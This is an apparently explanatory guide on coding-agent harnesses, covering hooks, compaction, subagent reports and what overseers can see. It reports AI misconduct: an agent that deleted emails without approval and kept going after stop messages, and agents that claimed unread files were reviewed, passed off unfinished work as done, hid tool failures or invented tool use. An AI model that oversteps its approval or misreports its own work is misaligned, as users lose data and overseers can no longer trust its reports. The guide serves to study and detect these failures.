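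Cursor's `afterFileEdit` event has no documented output either, so neither product's file-change event lets a hook notify the model. A harness may still add its own notice when it detects a change. An operator can test this by editing a file the agent has already read, then searching the next request for the new text.

If the harness doesn't notify the model that a file has changed, the operator can combine two hooks in Claude Code. A `FileChanged` hook adds the file's name to a list, and a `PostToolBatch` hook, which runs before the next request to the model, returns the list as `additionalContext`. This uses little context, but someone has to maintain both scripts and decide which files to watch.

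Anthropic also suggests running `git status --porcelain` after every successful tool call to see which files have changed. The command compares files with the last commit, so it is good at finding new files but can miss a formatter's changes. If Claude has already edited `auth.ts`, the file is listed both before and after Prettier runs. A script that compares checksums would detect Prettier's changes.

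Claude Code can record which files in a Git repository changed while a shell command ran and pass the list to a `PostToolUse` hook, which could forward it to Claude. Anthropic describes the list as best effort. It can miss a change or include a file that another process altered at the same time, and it leaves out files that Git ignores.

A hook can change both the files that commands use and the environment they run in. Hooks on `SessionStart` and a few other events can save environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Claude Code applies these variables before each later Bash command, but the command in Claude's context doesn't include them.

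For example, a hook might set `NODE_ENV=production` because one deployment script needs it. When Claude runs `npm install`, the installer skips development packages, which often include the test program. The installation succeeds, but the tests fail to start. Claude could find the cause by printing the variables with one short command, but it would first have to suspect the environment. On Windows, the problem may also depend on the shell: if any line in the file that stores the variables is more than a plain assignment, PowerShell commands receive none of them, while Bash commands still receive them all.

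### Results that are shortened, late or missing

When a successful shell command prints too much, Claude Code gives Claude a file path and a preview, as it does with long hook output. When a command fails, Claude Code can cut the middle of the text and insert a marker with the number of missing characters. If forty tests fail, Claude might receive only the first few failures and the last few.

Here the model can at least detect that something is missing. It can open the saved file or rerun a smaller group of tests, but either option takes another tool call and adds text to the context.

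The model can also hide a failure by shortening a result itself. If it runs `npm test | tail -5` to get only the last five lines, most shells return the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even if the tests fail. If those lines contain only timing information, the run looks successful. The shell's `pipefail` option prevents this by making the whole command fail when any part of it does.

A hook that runs too long may add nothing to the context. By default, Claude Code cancels a `UserPromptSubmit` hook after 30 seconds, discards its text and sends the prompt to Claude anyway. For example, the hook from the previous section that reports a release freeze could time out because the company's release calendar is slow. The user would see a notice that the hook timed out, but Claude would get a request to deploy with no mention of a freeze. Setting `onFailure: "block"` would stop the prompt instead,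 but a slow calendar would then hold up every request.

Canceling a hook doesn't undo the work it has already done. A formatter that reaches its time limit halfway through a project leaves some files changed and others as they were.

Callbacks in applications built with the Agent SDK work differently. If a `PreToolUse` callback times out, Claude Code blocks the tool call and normally reports to Claude that the hook didn't respond. Before version 2.1.210, it reported the timeout as a rejection by the user. Unattended sessions then stopped and waited for input, because the context contained a rejection that no user had made.

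Background hooks can finish too late to be useful. If the session is idle, the output of an `async` hook waits until the user next interacts with it. Claude can therefore report success, and the user can read that report, before Claude receives a failing test result. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code kills any background hook still running when the session closes, so the result may never arrive.

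An operator can use `asyncRewake` instead. If a hook with this setting exits with code 2, Claude Code wakes Claude immediately, even in an idle session. This requires an extra model request, and Claude may start editing files again after the user thought it had finished.

### What compaction can lose

A compaction summary may omit an instruction or the reason for a decision. The model can't infer the missing text from the summary, and may have no sign that anything is missing.

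A widely reported case from February 2026 may show the consequences. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. According to Goldman (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without approval.

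According to Yue, whose explanation Willison reproduces on his weblog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Screenshots of the chat show that between 6:01 and 6:03 PM she sent three messages telling the agent to stop, while it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer to end it.

Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one.

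Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent ignored Yue's later messages, since she sent them while it was already deleting emails. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current work. In that case, her chat window showed messages that weren't yet in the model's context. Similarly, in Claude Code, a message that the user queues with Enter doesn't interrupt the agent, but pressing Esc does.

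An operator can measure how often compaction loses instructions for a particular agent. In Claude Code, a `PostCompact` hook receives the new summary and can save it. The operator could put ten different instructions into each of twenty long sessions, compact the sessions, and count how many of the 200 instructions remain in the summaries. A person would need to check the summaries because compaction may reword an instruction or weaken it, for example from "don't delete anything until I approve" to "the user wants to review suggestions". The operator should then give the agent a chance to break some of the remaining instructions, since a model can have an instruction in its context and still not follow it.

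Hooks in Claude Code can reduce the loss. A `SessionStart` hook runs again after compaction and can restore a standing rule. For subagents, a `SubagentStart` hook can supply its text again on a later run if compaction has removed the first copy. A `PreCompact` hook can also block compaction, which leaves the conversation unchanged while the context has room, but the request fails if the context is too large for the model.

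A harness can keep a model's earlier actions in the context but drop the reasoning behind them. The model then has the edit it made but not the reason for it. If a user asks a week later why it chose a 30-minute timeout, the model might work out a sensible reason from the code and present it as the original one. As of January 2026, Codex sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each request.

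### Resumed and rewound sessions

When a user resumes a session, Claude Code restores a saved hook note such as "The current branch is `main`" unchanged, even if the user has since switched branches. The model cannot reliably tell how much time has passed unless the harness or a hook provides that information.

Since version 2.1.251, `SessionStart` hooks that run on resumption receive the number of seconds since the model's last response. Anthropic's example is a session resumed after 90 minutes. A hook could use this to add a note of a line or two, such as "This session resumed after 90 minutes. The current branch is now `release`." The old statement about `main` would still be in the context, so it is better to give the new value than just to warn that things may have changed.

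A user can also *fork* a session, which creates a second session that starts from the same conversation. From then on, each session records only its own actions. If both work on the same files, an edit made in one appears in the other as an unexplained change.

Rewinding creates a similar problem. Suppose Claude makes three edits, and the user then uses a checkpoint or version control to restore the earlier files but leaves the conversation in place. Claude's context still contains three successful edits that are no longer on disk. If the user asks for a small improvement to the third edit, Claude may try to change text that no longer exists. The resulting error would make it read the file again. But if the user asks "What have we changed so far?", Claude would get no error and would wrongly list the three edits.

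If the user rewinds the conversation but not the files, Claude has no record of edits that are still on disk and may make them again. The user can tell Claude what they restored or ask it to read the affected files. Rewinding both together keeps the files and the conversation consistent, but it can't reverse an email Claude sent or a change it made to a remote database.

### What a subagent's report leaves out

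If a subagent reports that all tests pass, the main agent can't tell from the report whether the subagent ran them, read an old log, or guessed.

The operator can get more information than the main agent does. When a subagent finishes in the foreground, a `PostToolUse` hook receives the number of tool calls it made and how long it ran. In Anthropic's example, the subagent made seven calls in about 48 seconds. The hook could pass the count to the main agent, and a report of passing tests with no tool calls would be suspicious. But seven calls don't prove that the subagent ran the tests. Confirming that requires inspecting the subagent's transcript or running the tests again. A script is usually better for this, because reading the transcript into the main agent's context would use up the space that the subagent was supposed to save.

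The subagent may not have received the task as the main agent wrote it, because a hook can rewrite the prompt, for example to add a rule against using the network. The main agent's context would still contain the original wording, and the subagent's report might answer a narrower question than the main agent asked. Conversely, a user reports in *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool* that Cursor 2.4.37 discarded a hook's new prompt without an error and gave the subagent the original.

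When the main agent launches a subagent in the background, it sees even less at first. The tool returns as soon as the subagent moves to the background, so the result shows only that the subagent was launched. A main agent that takes this result to mean the subagent has finished would report unfinished work as done.

### A ten-step session

Suppose an operator has set up three hooks in Claude Code. A path hook replaces `/tmp` with `/tmp/sandbox`, an existing folder, in every shell command. After each edit, a formatter hook runs Prettier and a test hook runs the full test suite in the background. Only the test hook sends Claude any text.

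The user wants a longer login timeout in `auth.ts` and a backup of the old file in `/tmp`. The user also tells Claude not to commit anything before a review.

| What happened | What the context contains | What the model can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The user makes the request. | The whole request | The task and its limits |
| 2. Claude requests `cp auth.ts /tmp/auth.ts.bak`. The path hook sends the copy to `/tmp/sandbox`. | The original command and a result without errors | That the backup is in `/tmp`, which is wrong |
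| 3. Claude reads `auth.ts`. | The current text of the file | What the file contains |
| 4. Claude adds a line with single quotation marks. | The edit as Claude wrote it | That the new line is in the file |
| 5. Prettier changes the quotation marks. | Nothing new | Perhaps that a formatter ran, if Claude has read the project's settings |
| 6. The full test suite starts in the background. | Nothing new | Nothing |
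| 7. Claude runs the three login tests, which pass, and reports success. | The passes and Claude's report | That the login tests pass, but nothing about the others |
| 8. The full suite finishes with two failures while the session is idle. | Nothing new | Nothing, because the harness hasn't sent the model a request |
| 9. The user asks for an update to the README file. The failures arrive on the same turn. | The request and the two failures | That its edit may have broken something |
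| 10. Compaction replaces the conversation. The summary omits the instruction not to commit. | The README request, the failures and a backup in `/tmp` | Nothing about the missing instruction |

After the tenth step, Claude might fix the failures, update the README and commit everything. If the user then asked for the backup, Claude would give the wrong location. It could make both mistakes without misstating anything in its context.

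### What it costs to close the gaps

The path hook can fix the second step by returning the note "This command ran with `/tmp/sandbox` in place of `/tmp`." The note adds a sentence to the context for each changed command. It also reveals the restriction to the agent, which an operator may not want if the agent is under test.

Asking Claude to check for the backup is less dependable, because its check may go through the same hook. If it ran `test -f /tmp/auth.ts.bak && echo yes`, the hook would change the path again, and the command would find the file in the sandbox and print "yes". This would seem to confirm Claude's false belief that the backup is at the original path. A reliable check has to bypass the hook. Claude's file-reading tool doesn't run a shell command, so it would try the real path and report that the file is missing.

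Reading the reformatted file again gives Claude the exact text. If `auth.ts` has 600 lines of 40 characters, each read adds about 24,000 characters to the context. A note such as "Prettier reformatted `auth.ts`" is much shorter but doesn't show what changed. It makes sense to send the note after every edit and have Claude reread the file only before it quotes or edits the reformatted code.

A note that a hook adds for the model can fail to reach it. In *preToolUse hook drops line range parameters (offset/limit) on ReadFile tool calls (v3.2.18)*, a reply on Cursor's behalf acknowledges that `postToolUse` hooks could log their added context successfully without the model receiving it. An operator who relies on these notes should confirm that the model receives them.

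The test failure shows up late mainly because the tests take time to run. If the full suite takes four minutes and Claude makes ten edits, running it in the foreground after each one adds forty minutes. A `Stop` hook could run it once, when Claude is about to finish, and send Claude back to work if anything fails. That adds four minutes, plus another four each time Claude has to try again. Claude would still learn about a mistake later than if the suite ran after every edit, and might have built more work on it by then.

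After compaction, a `SessionStart` hook can restore the instruction not to commit, but only if the operator knew about it in advance, whereas this user typed it into the chat. A more general hook could copy the user's messages from the saved transcript back into the context, but that would also restore every outdated request and use some of the space that compaction had freed.

If an unwanted commit would do real harm, the operator should use a `PreToolUse` hook to block `git commit` until a person has recorded an approval outside the conversation. This adds a step for the user each time, even for commits nobody would have objected to. The hook would also need to cover other ways of making a commit, such as a script that runs Git.

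## How accurately do models report what they did?

Models often misreport their own work, usually by claiming to have achieved more than they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. This rate doesn't show whether the model lacked the facts or had them and reported something else.

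### Four causes of one false sentence

Suppose an agent writes "All tests pass" when two tests are failing. There are four ways this can happen:

- **Undelivered:** the failures never reached the model, perhaps because a background hook was still running the tests.
- **Altered:** a hook removed the lines about the failures, or the model's own command kept only the end of the output.
- **Lost:** the model received the failures, but compaction dropped them before it wrote the report.
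- **Misreported:** the failures were in the context, and the model claimed success anyway.

If a model's report omits two test failures, only the exact request that produced the report can show that the model misreported. The saved transcript can't, because it may differ from that request. If the request contains the failures, the model had them. If only an earlier request contains them, the harness lost them before the model wrote the report. If no request contains them, the test program's raw output will show whether something altered the result or never delivered it.

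When a model reports an action that it never took, such as running tests, a reader can check its context for the tool call. If the context holds the whole session and contains no test run, the model had enough information to know that it hadn't run the tests. After compaction, a missing tool call is much weaker evidence, because the summary may have left it out.

Harness developers can make lost facts easier to recover. With GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Codex can keep notes from one context window to the next. The model can also search earlier windows, but it must first detect that there is something to search for.

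Most researchers compare a model's report with a transcript or the final state of a database. They can tell from this when a report is false, but often not why.

### From o3 to the 2026 system cards

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to run Python code in conversations where it had no tool for running code. One possible cause Transluce suggested was that the model no longer had its reasoning from earlier turns, so it made up an account of how it had reached an answer. Missing information is a reasonable explanation for a wrong answer to "How did you get this number?", but a less convincing one for a claim to have used a tool that nothing in the context described.

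Newer models invent tool use less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations* is an unofficial summary of the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In tests with prompts that required an ability the model didn't have, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models frequently wrote fake tool calls and fake results from a shell or a database, while Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

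Developers now also look for false claims about finished work. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic scores false completion claims in its system cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

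OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. This result about the model's actions doesn't show how honestly it reports them, because an agent could stop deleting files it shouldn't touch and still describe half-finished work as done.

### Files that agents claimed to have read

Smyth and colleagues came closest to isolating misreported facts. They asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a release check, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Each proprietary model ran in its maker's harness. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it entered the context of the agent or a subagent. Every collection fitted into every model's context window, so lack of space can't explain an unread file.

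Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining 19.6%. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
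| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but in two thirds of its incomplete runs it didn't report what it had left undone. It is the most honest model in the table if only false claims count, but Opus 5 would be more useful to someone who needs to know which files are still unread.

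In some of these cases, the main model may have delegated part of the reading to a subagent and repeated its false report. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest. The GPT models still gave misleading reports in nearly all their incomplete reviews when subagents were prohibited, so subagents can't explain those reports. Requiring subagents helped the Claude models complete more reviews, but it also raised the share of their incomplete reviews that had misleading reports. Some of Claude's false reports may therefore have begun with a subagent, which would fit Anthropic's warning about Opus 5.

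The false claims also hid missed defects. The files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but the admission warned their users.

These rates shouldn't be applied to everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler file collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

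### False claims in ordinary work

Yang and colleagues' 37% comes from more typical work. They randomly sampled sessions that developers had chosen to log in public repositories and took one report from each. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. Failing to run a test did not by itself count as unfaithful.

In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often after it had done some real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked.

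Yang and colleagues don't sort the claims by the four causes above, but some of the details allow a guess:

- An agent added four files to a list of six and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. It had both numbers and got the sum wrong.
- An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result named an older version of the code. The model had the evidence and misreported it.
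- An agent filtered a code checker's output down to the lines containing "Checked", then reported "All clean". Its own command had altered the result.
- An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the agent created the fix. Someone may have merged it without the agent receiving any notice.

After a user challenged such an error, sorting it out typically took another three user turns and between five and six minutes of recorded agent activity.

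*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Inaccurate reports made up 22.58% of these episodes. The episodes include only the inaccurate reports that developers noticed, so this figure isn't the share of all reports that were wrong. For 48.17% of the inaccurate reports, the conversation didn't show why the agent had been wrong.

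Tang and colleagues attribute 4.30% of all the episodes to the agent failing to carry forward earlier context, which suggests that lost facts are a fairly small part of the problem. The figure is weak evidence about undelivered facts, though, because a conversation log contains few signs of facts that never entered the conversation.

These rates can vary widely with the choice of denominator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. Agents failed the task in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those. False success therefore made up 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs. A company deciding whether to use such an agent might care about the 6%, but the 36% is more relevant to a customer whose refund never arrived, because that customer's run has already failed.

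Advani identified claims by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed", then compared them with the final state of a database. A human check agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. But the method doesn't examine each request, so it can't distinguish a model that ignored an error from one that never received it.

Agents' reports seem to be much more reliable when the agents admit that their work is incomplete. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents that build and improve other agents. It found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the work. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for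 one of them.

### Training models to confess

Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on *graders*, the programs or models that score answers during training. The graders had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. To stop the false claims, OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-5 to produce *confessions*. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model first gives its ordinary answer and then writes a separate confession about it. The reward for the confession's honesty doesn't depend on the reward for the task. This is meant to reduce the model's incentive to hide shortcuts, since admitting one doesn't lower the reward for its answer.

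An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gives results from five tests of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to only 95.3%, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed falsely after about 21% of the answers that contained none. Roughly one in five of its confessions was false. About 6% of the answers without a confession still contained a hallucination.

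These are good results for a filter that decides which answers a person should check. But the evaluations measured hallucinated statements, so they don't show how often the model would report that it had falsely claimed to have read a file or run a test.

Confession training is also limited in agent harnesses because, according to the article, a model won't confess to an error it hasn't detected. The training can therefore help when a model misreports facts it received, but not when the facts never reached the model, as with the real location of the redirected backup in the earlier example.

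*Split Personality Training* notes that training a model to confess changes the weights it uses for its normal work, which could in theory make it worse at its tasks. The paper's own method puts the honest persona in an add-on that researchers switch off while the main model works.

### Can a model know its actions other than through text?

If models could remember their actions directly, an operator could ask about a tool call that was no longer in the context. Research on *introspection*, a model's access to its own internal states, offers some evidence that models know things about themselves that aren't in the text, but it doesn't show that they have this kind of memory.

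The best-known experiments use *concept injection*, a method Lindsey introduced at Anthropic in 2025. A model represents ideas as patterns of internal activity. The researchers add the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while the model is working, then ask whether it detects an injected thought. They also run control trials with no injection.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models could sometimes detect an injected concept and name it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the success rate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20%, with almost no false alarms. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that was simply prone to reporting strange thoughts would also have reported them in the control trials. But the Anthropic paper cautions against taking the models' descriptions too literally. For example,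 Opus 4.1 may have been embellishing when it called an injected thought "overly intense".

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that information about an injection affected the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers, even when the model's answer denied the injection. Rivera and Africa, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, trained models to detect such interventions with up to 95.5% accuracy. So a model may have more information about its internal state than it normally reports.

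The models may be detecting only that something is unusual, not that it came from inside them. *Latent Introspection* cites experiments in which models couldn't reliably distinguish an injected pattern from a matching change to their input.

Once compaction has removed a tool call from a model's context, even perfect introspection wouldn't let the model recover it, because the model computes its internal activity from the context. Introspection also can't reveal whether a command ran or a hook changed its path, because those events happen outside the model.

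Lindsey also tested whether models can detect a *prefill*, words that someone else has put into the model's answer. A model that did this reliably through introspection might also detect a tool call that another program had added to its history, but that wouldn't show what the command had done.

Models are also poor at predicting their own habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their tendencies with their behaviour. Direct questions produced an average correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The best indirect method reached 0.22, and asking about AI assistants in general did nearly as well, at 0.16. Asking an agent "How often do you claim success without checking?" is therefore unlikely to produce a useful answer.

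### Is it the training or the missing information?

On one view, models misreport mainly because of how developers train them. A grader that sees only the model's report may reward a convincing false claim of finished work as much as finished work. This hardly matters for easy tasks, which take little effort to do, but it matters more for long and tedious ones, because claiming to have read 80 files takes much less effort than reading them.

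The file-review results fit this view well, because the agents had access to their tool calls, the files fitted in the context window, and nobody had pressured the agents to lie. OpenAI's earlier fix doesn't seem to have been enough, since the GPT-5.6 models came out after it and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. But Smyth and colleagues didn't vary the training, so they present the link to rewards only as a possible explanation.

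All nine false reports in *AgentSWE* claimed completion. This adds less to the evidence for a training problem than it may seem to, because an agent that receives no information about a failure will also usually report success.

The opposing view is that models report honestly when they have clear information, so harnesses should supply it. The best evidence for this is *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). The study asked a model for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. Its main analysis covers 688 questions, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model.

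When the tool returned an explicit error, the model gave no dishonest answers under the researchers' standard prompt. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%.

Part of this striking difference depends on the definition of dishonesty. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as fabricated if the model repeats the unusable text as the value. A customer who reads "Your balance is [REDACTED]" has received a bad answer but probably won't believe it. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much worse, but the headline rate counts both as fabrication.

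The model's context did contain a sign of the failure, the word "[REDACTED]". Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, although the instruction gave the model no new facts about the tool call. The model could recognise most of the failures when it had to check for them, but it didn't always do so by default.

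Models don't always report a tool's failure honestly, even when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. In one type of task, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but the tools that could read it were all broken and generally returned error messages. Kimi K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of these tasks, and GPT-4.1, the best model, in 27.5%. All 11 models are now old, but Sethi and colleagues' main model is from the same generation.

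The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which probably explains much of their disagreement. A model has no sensible way to guess an account balance, but it can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question about a document it couldn't open. Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats made concealment more common. So a clear error message seems to prevent concealment best when the model has no plausible answer to give instead.

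The training explanation has more support for the false reports in these studies. Training may not be the main cause of false reports in general, though, because the studies are much better at detecting facts the agent received and misreported than facts it never received. Yang and colleagues, for example, checked each claim against the agent's own records and left it unresolved if the records were insufficient. If a hook had changed a file without the agent's knowledge, the agent's false description of that file could have matched its records and been counted as faithful.

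An operator can test which explanation applies to a particular agent by taking a saved request in which two test failures are clearly visible, making a copy with the failures removed, and asking the model for a final report 20 times from each version. If the model reports the failures when they are present, better routing should fix the problem. If it reports success about equally often from both versions, giving it more information won't help, and the operator needs a different model or a check that doesn't depend on the report.

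## What can the people overseeing an agent see?

An overseer can usually consult four records of an agent's work: the screen, the saved transcript, telemetry, and the files or systems the agent acted on. None of them is complete. In Claude Code, a hook can change the text on the screen without changing the transcript, or change the model's copy of a tool result without changing telemetry. Two people who check different records can therefore disagree in good faith about what happened.

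### Where the records disagree

The screen is the easiest record to read and to alter. A `MessageDisplay` hook changes only what the user sees. Anthropic says that while a reply is streaming, Claude Code passes each batch of finished lines to the hook, waits, and displays whatever text the hook returns.

If the hook removes server names, the user might read "I restarted [removed]" while a colleague who opens the transcript reads the real name. The user can't learn the name by asking Claude, because the hook removes it from the answer too.

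The hook is a weak way to protect secrets. It receives only Claude's prose, so a server name in a command's output stays on the screen. If the hook crashes or exceeds its time limit (ten seconds by default), Claude Code displays the original text. A multi-line secret, such as a private key, could also be split across two batches, and a pattern that looks for the whole key would then miss it. A test in a non-interactive run wouldn't reveal this problem, because the hook receives each message whole in that mode.

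Telemetry can differ from what the model received, because it captures a tool's result before a `PostToolUse` hook replaces it. In the earlier example of an import that skipped 40 customer records, the hook removed the lines about the skipped records before Claude received the result. A monitoring team could find those lines in telemetry and wrongly conclude that Claude had lied about the records. The customers' email addresses, which the hook was supposed to remove, could also end up in the monitoring system.

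| What happens in Claude Code | Where the text is changed or missing | Where an overseer can find the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A `MessageDisplay` hook rewrites a reply | The screen | The transcript; verbose mode |
| A `PostToolUse` hook replaces a tool's result | The model's context | Telemetry |
| A hook adds context | The chat on screen | The transcript |
| A hook blocks a prompt | The model's context | The notice to the user; the transcript |
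| A subagent carries out a task | The main session's transcript | The subagent's own transcript, in a separate folder |

The fourth row means the transcript can contain text the model never received. When a hook blocks a prompt, Claude Code writes the notice to the transcript, and by default the notice includes the whole prompt. An operator can leave the prompt out of the notice, but Anthropic warns that the text may still appear in the transcript and in the user's prompt history. An investigator who finds a password in either place can't assume it reached the model.

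The files and systems themselves are the best evidence of what changed, but they often don't show who changed it. A log can be accurate and still omit an important effect. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system that keeps a ledger of the messages between its components. Xie explicitly excludes from this ledger any file or network access that a component performs directly, so a component could delete a file without the ledger recording it.

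### What the screen condenses

A long session produces more text than most people will read, so interfaces shorten it. Claude Code collapses long command output and shows how many lines are hidden. Its default view also summarises searches and file reads, and hides most of a subagent's work until the user presses a keyboard shortcut.

These summaries can be wrong. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for commands that deleted or overwrote files but appeared in the transcript view as a search or a read. One was `find -delete`, which deletes the files it finds. Another was `cat a > b`, which overwrites file `b` with the contents of file `a`. A user who relied on the summary line would have thought that the agent hadn't changed any files.

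Anthropic has fixed several smaller faults of this kind:

- Collapsed output sometimes gave the wrong number of hidden lines, according to Anthropic.
- Notices that an agent had stopped didn't correctly identify who had stopped it, Anthropic reports.
- Background agents stayed on the list as "failed" or "completed" after someone had resumed them, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*.

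In each case the harness misinformed the overseer, and the model could have done nothing wrong.

Claude Code also hides the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads the product and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, explained that a February 2026 change removes thinking from the interface because most people don't look at it. He said the change doesn't affect the thinking itself. It also saves time because Anthropic no longer has to summarize the reasoning for display. Users can turn the summaries back on, but these don't show the full reasoning.

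Some developers value being able to read an agent's reasoning. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where some attendees felt pushed out of the programming process and noted that the reasoning text had gone. A commenter on Hacker News said he often saw Claude reason that it needed to look for several things and then not look for them. He would interrupt it when this happened, but couldn't once the text was hidden.

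### The dispute over file names

In early 2026 Anthropic changed what Claude Code displayed when the model read files. According to Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, the file names were replaced by a count, such as "Read 3 files", and users had to use a keyboard toggle to see the details.

Cherny, again posting as bcherny, gave Anthropic's reasons. The first version of Claude Code could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but by the time of his post it often ran for minutes, hours or days and made many more tool calls. Users had complained about the amount of output. Terminals also have little room and a single font size, and some are slow to draw text. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

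The critics mostly wanted the file paths back, not all the output. One user had often noticed Claude reading the wrong files and interrupted it to give better directions. A chief technology officer said that words such as "payment" appeared in unrelated parts of his company's code, so he wanted to check in the first three seconds that Claude was in the right part and then move on to other work.

The most serious complaint in the thread under bcherny's post came from a developer who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. He has to listen to long output line by line, where a sighted user could skip past it. He couldn't tell from the short version what the agent was doing with his code, and the old verbose mode gave him far too much to listen to. The file names had given him a usable amount of detail between the two.

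Another user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files. Cherny replied that Anthropic was looking for a balance and didn't want to hide everything. He expected that it might hide more as models improved, but didn't think they were good enough yet.

Anthropic kept the condensed view as the default and didn't add a separate setting for file names. Instead, it changed verbose mode to list the paths, and moved the thinking, subagent output and hook output behind Ctrl+O. Most of the critics could now get the information they had asked for, but several kept rejecting verbose mode in the thread because they remembered the old version. Cherny conceded that Anthropic probably should have renamed the mode.

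The critics had the better argument about file names specifically. A path is short and appears early, and a person who knows the project can tell at a glance whether it is the wrong one. A count is also short, but it appears later and doesn't let that person recognize a wrong file.

An operator can also restore the file names with a `PostToolUse` hook on the `Read` tool that sends each path to the user through `systemMessage`. The hook would miss files that Claude reads with a shell command. It would also miss files that the user mentions with `@`, because Claude Code inserts those without a tool call, though the user presumably knows about them already.

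### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt shows the user a proposed tool call to approve or deny. If a hook requested the prompt, the label described earlier also shows the hook's source.

The permission prompt can't show what the call will do. If Claude asks to run `npm test`, the user sees only that command, but it runs whatever the project's files define as its tests. If Claude has just edited those files, the user has to remember the edit to judge the command. The prompt also doesn't show hooks that run afterwards or anything the agent read before deciding to make the call.

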